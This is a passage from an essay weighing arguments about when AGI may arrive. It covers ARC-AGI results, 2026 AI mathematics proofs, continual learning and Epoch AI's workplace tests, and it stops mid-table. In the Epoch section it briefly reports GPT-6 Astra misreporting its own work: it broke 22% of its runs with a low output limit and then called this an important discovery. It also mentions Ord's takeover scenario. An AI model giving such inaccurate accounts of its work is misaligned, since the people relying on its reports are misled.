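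The doubt should still affect a forecast. Suppose someone gives even odds that current methods suffice, and thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if they do and a 20% chance if they do not. Her overall estimate is 40%. If a critic then convinces her that current methods will certainly fall short, her estimate halves to 20%. She has no reason to go to zero unless she also thinks that no other route could work by 2032, which would need a separate argument that a survey about scaling does not provide.

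### Obstacles that nobody has met yet

One can agree with Wood that the remaining distance is unknown and still think it is probably long, as the software engineer Steve Newman does in *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 blog post from Second Thoughts. He compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because progress is amazingly fast but there is still very far to go. Most people, he writes, picture it either as a speedboat rapidly crossing a lake or as a rowboat whose tired occupant still has far to go.

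Newman infers the width from how people test AI. They mostly use self-contained tasks with clear right answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train an AI on. Nobody was asking an AI to manage a room full of eight-year-olds or sort out an underperforming team, so people couldn't see what would go wrong. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It looks ready to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate, and that it can only follow preprogrammed plans.

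The earlier post *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023) gives self-driving cars as a real example. The cars did well in an American government contest in 2007. Sixteen years later they had driven millions of miles without a driver, but they were still not ready for general use. Each problem that engineers solved revealed how many more there were. A car has to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter a fire engine. People also found that they could disable the cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnet, and one car drove into wet concrete.

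This adds a fourth outcome to Wood's thought experiment, in which the project succeeds and thereby reveals an eighth missing ability. Ord has a similar worry about benchmarks. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that AI repeatedly goes from weak scores to near-perfect ones, but nobody knows whether one more layer of capability remains after that or ten.

Newman's argument is a good reason to expect that simple extrapolation from current successes will give dates that are too early, but it does not show by how much. He says it is suggestive rather than proof. A reader commented on the Second Thoughts post that several of the examples reflect a lack of access more than a lack of intelligence. For example, an AI cannot reminisce with someone's old friend because nobody has told it what the two of them did together.

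An obstacle can also disappear soon after people notice it. Newman cites extended reasoning as an ability that did not come from scale and needed a new training method. OpenAI used that method in o1 less than two years after it released GPT-4. In August 2025, Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that current AIs were not AGI but that he did not know why. He doubted that LLMs could learn a truly new idea from a few examples, because they struggled with the ARC-AGI puzzles of the time. A little over a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 came close to a perfect score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Newman may well be right that more gaps will appear, but these two closed too quickly to suggest that AGI is far away.

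### A monkey in a tree

Newman at least thinks that AI research is heading in the right direction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's earliest and most persistent critics, doubted even that. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts his attack on the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". Mitchell, a computer scientist, found the same talk of first steps around IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its Watson system and OpenAI's GPT-3.

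Chess shows how the mistake happens. People once assumed that a computer would have to think to play well. Then programmers built strong chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else.

Dreyfus's point is a serious problem for anyone who predicts AGI by extending a line of rising test scores. It is not a problem for Wood, who already grants that current methods probably do not lead to AGI, but it is awkward for sceptics who expect a long wait because LLMs are so limited. If LLMs are the tree and the missing idea is the rocket, we cannot use the height of the tree to predict when someone will invent rockets. Sceptics who think LLMs are irrelevant to AGI therefore cannot consistently use the shortcomings of LLMs to measure how far away it is.

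The comparison also fits LLMs less well than it fitted chess programs. Climbing trees does not help anyone design a rocket, but a model that writes most of a laboratory's code can help build its own replacement, even if its design is a dead end. The laboratory can also train the replacement on the same chips.

### The voyages that found nothing

People remember Columbus because he found land. The Vivaldi brothers left Genoa in 1291 to look for a sea route to India, and nobody heard from them again. A ruler who studied only Columbus when deciding whether to fund explorers would fund too many.

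Some well-funded AI efforts have failed before. Mitchell describes how companies in the early 1980s took up expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Japan invested heavily in its Fifth Generation project, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The systems all had the same weakness: they could not cope with situations their designers had not anticipated. By the end of the decade, enthusiasm and funding had collapsed. Wood's observation that many well-financed projects are now searching would also have been true in the early 1980s.

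Some approaches fail only because they are tried too early. Neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s worked on simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. Around 2010, with far more data, faster chips and better training methods, they could. So an old paper may already contain the idea that AGI needs, even though nobody could make it work at the time. This makes a short wait more plausible, but an idea can also exist for decades without anyone getting much use from it.

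Wood's own list of promising directions gives some sense of the odds. Transpolitica set out fifteen ways AI might improve over the following five to ten years. Two of them, learning language from huge amounts of text and training on synthetic data, are central to today's leading models. Quantum computing, brain-inspired chips and attempts to build sentient machines have so far contributed little to those models. Wood also calculated that pairing the approaches would give 120 combinations, though he admitted that many might add little. The number of options is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't show how likely each one is to work.

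There is also no neutral way to choose which past attempts to count. A sceptic will pick the 1980s and an optimist the years since 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) describes this habit, which some forecasters call "reference class tennis", in an argument about whether AI could destroy humanity. One side says that none of a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, and the other replies that more intelligent human species have always wiped out the species they came from. Both comparisons sound reasonable, but they don't settle the question. Estimating a fair success rate for new AI ideas would require a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

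### Were language models the unexpected discovery?

Wood predicted that news of an AUI might come "one day soon". LLMs are the obvious candidate. They are not AGI and have plainly changed history, so they qualify if they were unexpected.

The transformer was already a year old when Wood published his post, and OpenAI had released GPT-1 the month before, so in terms of his Columbus analogy the voyage had already begun. His later Transpolitica chapter listed GPT-3 among the known directions. He described its results as surprising but thought it lacked any genuine understanding, and he expected later versions to *appear* to have more common sense.

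The method's capabilities surprised many people, including experts who were watching it closely. Newman wrote in Second Thoughts in 2023 that five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that excelling in an advanced school biology exam required substantial reasoning. He thought GPT-4 did it with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. 80,000 Hours reported that by 2026 models could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day and were making breakthroughs on famous mathematical problems. According to the same article, its host recorded a video on why experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it.

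LLMs therefore seem to fit Wood's description, although researchers already knew about language models but were wrong about what they could do. This gives him some support, but not much, because his prediction was so loose. He gave no date and no test for what would count as unexpected or as changing history, and in such an active field something was likely to qualify eventually. He also suggested, more specifically, that AGI might follow an AUI within months or less. That has not happened in the four years since ChatGPT, although AI now does much of the programming for its successors.

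Critics who said in 2018 that deep learning needed further ideas can still claim they were right about the method. Any who also said that nothing important would happen for decades were badly wrong about the next eight years. Wood warned about this combination of being right about the method and wrong about the timing.

### Why ignorance does not favour any date

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. He says that people reasoned this way about AI for years, treating the lack of a firm date as if it were a distant date. He replies that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

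The Columbus argument shows that a missing idea might be close, not that it probably is. It can easily lead people to conclude that AGI is near because nobody knows how far away it is. This is the same mistake as concluding, for the same reason, that AGI is far away.

Alexander suggests that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That works for a single yes-or-no question but not for a date. Anyone who gave 50% to "AGI by 2030" and also 50% to "AGI by 2050" would be claiming that it could not arrive in the twenty years between. Spreading the probability evenly does not help much, because it can be done in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the wait is between 1 and 100 years. If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 9%. If she instead treats a wait of 1 to 10 years as being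 as likely as one of 10 to 100, the chance is 50%. Both choices look neutral, and the Columbus story gives no reason to prefer either.

Ord thinks it would be a mistake for a government minister to hear that experts disagree and then pick the most convenient date (*Broad Timelines*, Forethought, 2026). If volcanologists gave a 20% chance of an eruption next year, a mayor could not ignore the risk just because no eruption was also a credible outcome. Ord gives an 80% probability that AI meeting a higher bar than AGI will arrive in 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. This AI could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and would double the pace of science and technology.

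The Columbus argument can justify little more than a range like Ord's, and even the width of that range comes partly from other evidence, chiefly how much informed people disagree and how unsure many of them are individually. His median comes entirely from other evidence, as do Wood's dates. In the Transpolitica chapter, Wood called AGI by 2030 credible and AGI before 2050 more so, citing rising investment, cheaper computing and a growing number of trained researchers. Those are claims about how fast people are searching, and a forecaster can check them.

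## Testing the claim that models cannot go beyond their training data

Critics who name a specific limit often argue that an LLM can rearrange known answers but cannot find anything truly new, because it learns from what people have already written. If they are right, current methods cannot reach AGI, because capable humans regularly handle situations that nobody has written about. Critics mean different things by "new", though, and the results of 2026 refute some versions of the claim but provide little evidence against others.

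### What critics mean by "new"

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks that a model stores a vast collection of solution patterns, retrieves whichever best fits the problem, and fills in the details. He thinks a person can instead build a new picture of the problem and correct it until it matches. His evidence includes simple mistakes that models make, such as answering an altered version of a famous riddle as if it were the original. He expects each mistake to disappear with the next model, while others of the same kind persist.

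Such mistakes have at least become rarer. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes results on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions, including one that requires noticing that ice melts in a frying pan. Strong high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored roughly half that, but by March 2026 the best models scored about as well as people.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) uses a geometric example to explain the doubt about whether models can go beyond their training data. Suppose someone has measured the distance from a crossroads to points 1, 2 and 3 km along a straight road. Estimating the distance to a point at 2.5 km is interpolation, and estimating it for a point at 10 km is extrapolation. Estimating the distance to a farm 3 km along the road and 4 km off to one side is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the farm lies outside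 the line that contains all the data. The answer is 5 km, but finding it takes an idea that is not in the measurements, in this case Pythagoras's theorem. The doubt about AI is that models interpolate and extrapolate well along the directions in their data but never hyperpolate.

This claim is more careful than the common complaint that neural networks "only interpolate", which is false if taken literally. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the convex hull of its training examples, roughly the region a tight wrapping around them would enclose. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that as the number of dimensions grows, the chance of a new case falling inside the hull approaches zero unless the number of examples grows exponentially. A photograph has thousands of dimensions, so an ordinary image classifier extrapolates almost every time it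 correctly labels a new one.

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applies the claim to concepts. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he proposed removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data while leaving in momentum and rotation, then giving the model some examples and time to think. He would be surprised and impressed if it could answer questions about angular momentum correctly.

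Nobody seems to have run the experiment, and Benson-Tilsen later lost confidence in it. A commenter said that a reasoning model would probably notice the relevant quantity, **r** × **p** (position combined with momentum), if several problems depended on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him much, and called his own example underspecified. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail well before anyone wrote down the cross product (the × in that formula), so it was unclear whether the experimenter should delete the cross product too. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are spread across a long history and have no clear boundaries along which to remove them.

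### Two findings from 2025

The best-known experimental support for the claim is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Extended reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and just before that point the models began to reason less, although they were still within their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

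Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Apple had required a complete list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs. For 15 discs that is 32,767 moves, more than the models could write in one answer. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one. Apple had also included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, and had given the models zero on them.

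These objections do not explain all of Apple's results. The models were failing at around ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves would have fitted within the output limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing of 11, perhaps because the internet contains many more worked examples of Tower of Hanoi. This fits Ruthenis's account of stored patterns quite well. But the results come from early 2025 models working without tools, and a system that can write and run a program does not have to list a thousand moves from memory.

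The other finding concerned reinforcement learning, the training stage that was supposed to take models past imitation. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after the training, giving each many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

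1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue's team found that the trained models solved more problems when each model had a single attempt, but that the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. They concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

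Later work weakened this conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. When they also graded the reasoning, the untrained models' advantage disappeared. A team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles the original had failed on every attempt. Training on office work likewise taught the K2 model a few tasks it had failed on every attempt. Yue's result probably holds for short training runs on narrow sets of problems.

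The distinction also matters less than it seems to. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 1% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 10²⁰, so in practice the model would never find the solution. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, that chance rises to 35%. The model can now solve the problem, even though training added no new kind of step.

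### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure what a system can learn on the spot rather than what it already knows. He published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver has to infer the rule from a few example pairs and apply it to a new grid.

| Version | Early score | Later score |
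|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | 0.50% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard harness, 100% with a developer's own (December 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 figure for ARC-AGI-2, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the launch score for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on its own and 100% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves.

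Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was fast. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Part of the early failure came from how ARC Prize ran the models rather than from a limit on reasoning, as had happened with Apple's puzzles. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on the benchmark, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the gap to memory. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general settings like these as fair, but not a harness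 built for the test.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so the strongest evidence against pure retrieval is how the systems play. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on an open-source LLM, ran it without internet access on a single graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. He did not train it on the test games. During each game, the system tried a few actions, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out.

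GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI would need much more trial and error than people, even in games it solved. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people take. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

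That is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only apply stored solutions. It is weaker evidence about hyperpolation, because the designers had already set the moves and goal of every game.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better place to look for novelty, because an open conjecture has no known proof to look up. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes an early test in which four mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and got small improvements on 23. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

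Much larger results followed. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one set of polynomial equations can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of reach. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime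 numbers, followed in November. Faisal credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

The unit distance result is the easiest of these to take apart. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, but a square grid does better. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance is one unit turns all of these into unit distances. With well-chosen larger distances, the number of pairs grows roughly as

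*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for some constant *c*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the count eventually stays below *n*^(1 + δ) for every fixed δ above zero.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this bound. Mathematicians can treat grid points as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, which occupy many dimensions, and projected pieces of them back onto the plane. In a system of size *d*, such a piece has about *A*ᵈ points, and each point has about *B*ᵈ others exactly one unit away, for some fixed *A* and *B* greater than 1. Since *n* is about *A*ᵈ, each point has about *n*^(log *B* / log *A*) others one unit away, and this exponent does not shrink as *n* grows. The construction needs infinitely many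 number systems that stay well behaved as *d* grows, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to get them.

Both main ingredients were therefore decades old and presumably in the training data. The new part was seeing that a theorem from algebraic number theory could settle a question about points on a plane. Looking for a counterexample was also a good decision, since most specialists believed the conjecture. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

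Ruthenis could accept all this. He had already allowed that LLMs might automate formal mathematics without having new ideas, because they can work with more information at once than a person and draw on far more theorems. But he would then have to say that a problem specialists had failed to solve for eighty years needed no new idea. He could define "new idea" that strictly, but then most good mathematical research would not contain one either, and AGI only has to match capable humans. If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, it is even harder to describe as a recombination.

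In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski suggested that LLMs might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. That limit would still include all of mathematics, because every theorem follows from axioms that people already know. The difficulty is finding the proofs, and in 2026 AI systems found several that people had missed.

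OpenAI also used an early version of Astra to settle ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success, so these results do not show how often AI succeeds. A forecaster would need to know that to estimate how useful these systems are for research. But one real exception is enough to refute the claim that models *cannot* go beyond their training data, whatever the success rate.

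### Checking answers and choosing questions

A narrower doubt is that AI makes discoveries only where a computer can check them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests a possible reason. A model that goes beyond its training data produces new truths and new falsehoods together, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio between them. The falsehoods do little harm in mathematics, where a proof checker can discard thousands of failed proofs. A historian or a company's head of strategy would have to sort the good ideas from the plausible bad ones without such a tool.

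However, checkability does not fully explain where discovery has accelerated. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a marked acceleration in mathematical discovery and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It found nothing comparable in the public records for algorithmic optimisation, such as record times for training a small language model, although these are easy to check by timing. METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) similarly concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test of inventing training methods.

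Another doubt is that in each of the famous cases, a person had already decided what was worth proving and stated it precisely, which can be a large part of the achievement. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős posed his problem in 1946.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the most developed argument of this kind in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). He distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He says they lack abduction, the step that supplies new premises. In a 1952 letter, Einstein drew this step as a jump from experience to axioms, with no logical path between them. Zahavy's main example is general relativity. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) explains his argument, no data had decisively undermined Newton's physics when Einstein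 began, so compressing the data better would not have produced the theory. Einstein reached it by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and Zahavy concludes that an LLM without bodily experience cannot do the same.

The claim that models need bodies looks weak. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) notes that Zahavy extends his argument to mathematics, where a model would have to simulate "the abstract landscape of formal systems". A model can explore that landscape without a body, and can keep practising there as long as the computing is funded. In the natural sciences, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) points to hypotheses from the AI system Co-Scientist. Laboratories later confirmed some of its predictions.

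The part of the claim about premises is stronger. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested some of it by giving models problems whose stated conditions ruled out the answer they would normally give. Several models dropped their usual answer and found a correct one. But the researchers had supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions to give up and what could replace them. No result from 2026 clearly shows an AI doing that without help. Few human scientists do it on Einstein's scale either, so a system could fall well short of him and still be AGI. The relevant standard is the ordinary researcher, who regularly picks a decent problem and sometimes comes up with a useful concept.

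### A result to name in advance

Benson-Tilsen has come closer than most critics to saying what would change his mind. In July 2023 he roughly agreed with a commenter who took his view to imply that, for three years, LLMs would produce no new concept that gained wide use in an existing field, for example through a widely cited paper. By the end of that period, in July 2026, no concept invented by an AI seems to have clearly qualified, though the unit distance construction was only two months old. He also said he would become much more worried if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate.

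Benson-Tilsen also explained why a single success would not impress him. A short script can print thousands of definitions, and a few of them will be useful by luck. A fair test therefore has to limit the number of tries. A forecaster could use this one:

1. Before the test, independent researchers choose a field that they think lacks good concepts.
2. An AI system gets the field's literature and as much computing as it needs, but no problem to solve and no hints.
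3. It submits at most twenty new concepts, each with a case for why it matters.
4. Specialists rate them alongside twenty from recent human papers, without knowing which are which.
5. The system passes if its concepts rate at least as highly on average, and if within two years three unconnected groups have used one of them to solve a problem of their own.

Other tests are cheaper, but their results are harder to interpret. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, is aiming it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. A low first score would mean little, given what happened to ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it arrives at relativity. Success would be very strong evidence against the claim, but failure would be ambiguous because far less text survives from that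 period than today's models need.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods cannot produce useful new concepts. She gives a system a 50% chance of passing the five-step test by the end of 2029 if current methods can produce such concepts, and a 5% chance if they cannot, to allow for luck and generous judges. A pass would lower her probability that current methods have this limit from 50% to about 9%, while no pass by the deadline would raise it only to about 66%. A proof of one more famous conjecture should barely change her estimate, because after 2026 she should expect such proofs whether or not the limit exists.

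## Testing the claim that models cannot learn on the job

A new employee may be of little use in the first week and hard to replace after six months, because by then she knows which clients need careful handling, why the company abandoned its old pricing, and what her manager means by "a short report". A deployed LLM's parameters, or weights, don't change after training, so it has the same abilities on its thousandth day at a company as on its first. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this lack of continual learning is the most important gap between current AI and AGI.

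### Why developers freeze the weights

The traditional reason for the claim is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's review of the field, this problem has shrunk. Large networks forget less than small ones, especially after broad pretraining, and today's models go through several very different training stages without losing most of what they learned before. Older research on forgetting is of limited help because it mostly studied models that learn to recognise new categories of things, a focus that *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises.

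Cost now matters more. A provider keeps each answer cheap by running the same weights for many customers at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 overview, points out that giving each customer separate weights would prevent this. The provider would also have to store every version and do extra computation for every update. Someone would have to decide which conversations are worth learning from, then check that the update had not made the model worse at something else.

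### What companies use instead

The simplest substitute for learning on the job is a long context window. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and models learn quickly from what is in it. In a June 2025 post on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described writing an essay with an LLM. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions became good. By the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

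Even within a session, the context window eventually fills up, and the software replaces the history with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

Written notes last longer. A model can keep files about a project and reread them at the start of each session, or the software can search a store of documents and insert the ones that look relevant. These methods lose anything the search misses and anything people could not put into words. Patel compares them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. No instructions would be good enough to teach someone to play this way. Notes work much better for facts, such as a client's billing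 address, than for skills.

Periodic retraining changes a model's weights, so what it learns this way lasts. But the new version usually arrives months later and contains little of what happened at any particular company. Training a skill also tends to require many examples or an automatic way to check the results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because nobody would build a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides and then another for its next small task. A person can learn such things from a few remarks by a colleague.

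### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel uses this gap to explain why AI had been less useful to the economy than its test scores suggested. He rejects the usual explanation, that companies take a long time to adopt any new technology, as "cope", a comforting excuse. He notes that skilled immigrants start working in a new economy almost immediately, an example he borrows from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to hire, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and a company that had tested one copy would know what the next was like. If such an AI existed, Patel says, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

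He also points out that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that most of this would be a waste of money if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon.

Anthropic is a useful test case because few firms have adopted AI so thoroughly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as AI agents spread. Individual employees also produced more as they took up new AI tools. This suggests that adoption matters and that other firms could get more from existing models than they do. However, the models were also improving over the same period, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

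Other findings fit Patel's view better. By August 2026, agents that employees worked with interactively were logging six times as many hours as the employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By contrast, a manager reads much less of an employee's work after six months, because by then both know what tends to go wrong. So slow adoption probably explains part of the gap, and the need to supervise AI explains another part that faster adoption would not remove.

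That leaves open whether learning is the ability AI lacks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Dwarkesh Podcast that something else usually held models back. He said that in software engineering they could not yet match people who had three hours for a task, mainly because they were poor agents or became confused. Models have since moved well beyond that three-hour mark without any lasting learning after deployment, which supports his view.

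### Epoch AI's test of real work

The research group Epoch AI tested how close models are to doing its own staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 realistic tasks each, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire would get. It had one attempt per task, with no human help.

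The best models in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported this as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's visual style.

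The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Only two, both Claude models, met the lower standard of matching a contractor, and only at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

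"None on any task" makes the result sound slightly worse than it was. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that work.

The test is also weaker evidence about continual learning than it might seem, because it resembles an employee's first day more than her sixth month. Nobody corrected the models and let them try again. Mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery is poor judgement, which more experience at Epoch might or might not fix. If the two rounds are comparable, replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 gained 17 points without any learning on the job. A better test of Patel's claim would repeat the tasks with feedback every week and compare how fast the models and the new hires improve.

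### How much practice a machine needs

Lasting learning is of little use at work if it takes a million examples. AI training has long had poor sample efficiency, meaning that systems learn little from a given amount of data or practice. The classic example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, compares AlphaStar's 60,000 years of self-play with the 23 years of practice a professional would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, a deliberate exaggeration. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents who played it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing about them.

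To use a similarly exaggerated estimate for language, someone who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 30 years would read about 2.6 billion words, or roughly 3.5 billion tokens. The Institute of Foundation Models pretrained its largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion tokens.

The ratio is smaller for computation. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, though such estimates are very uncertain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer.

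| What the comparison counts | AI system | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
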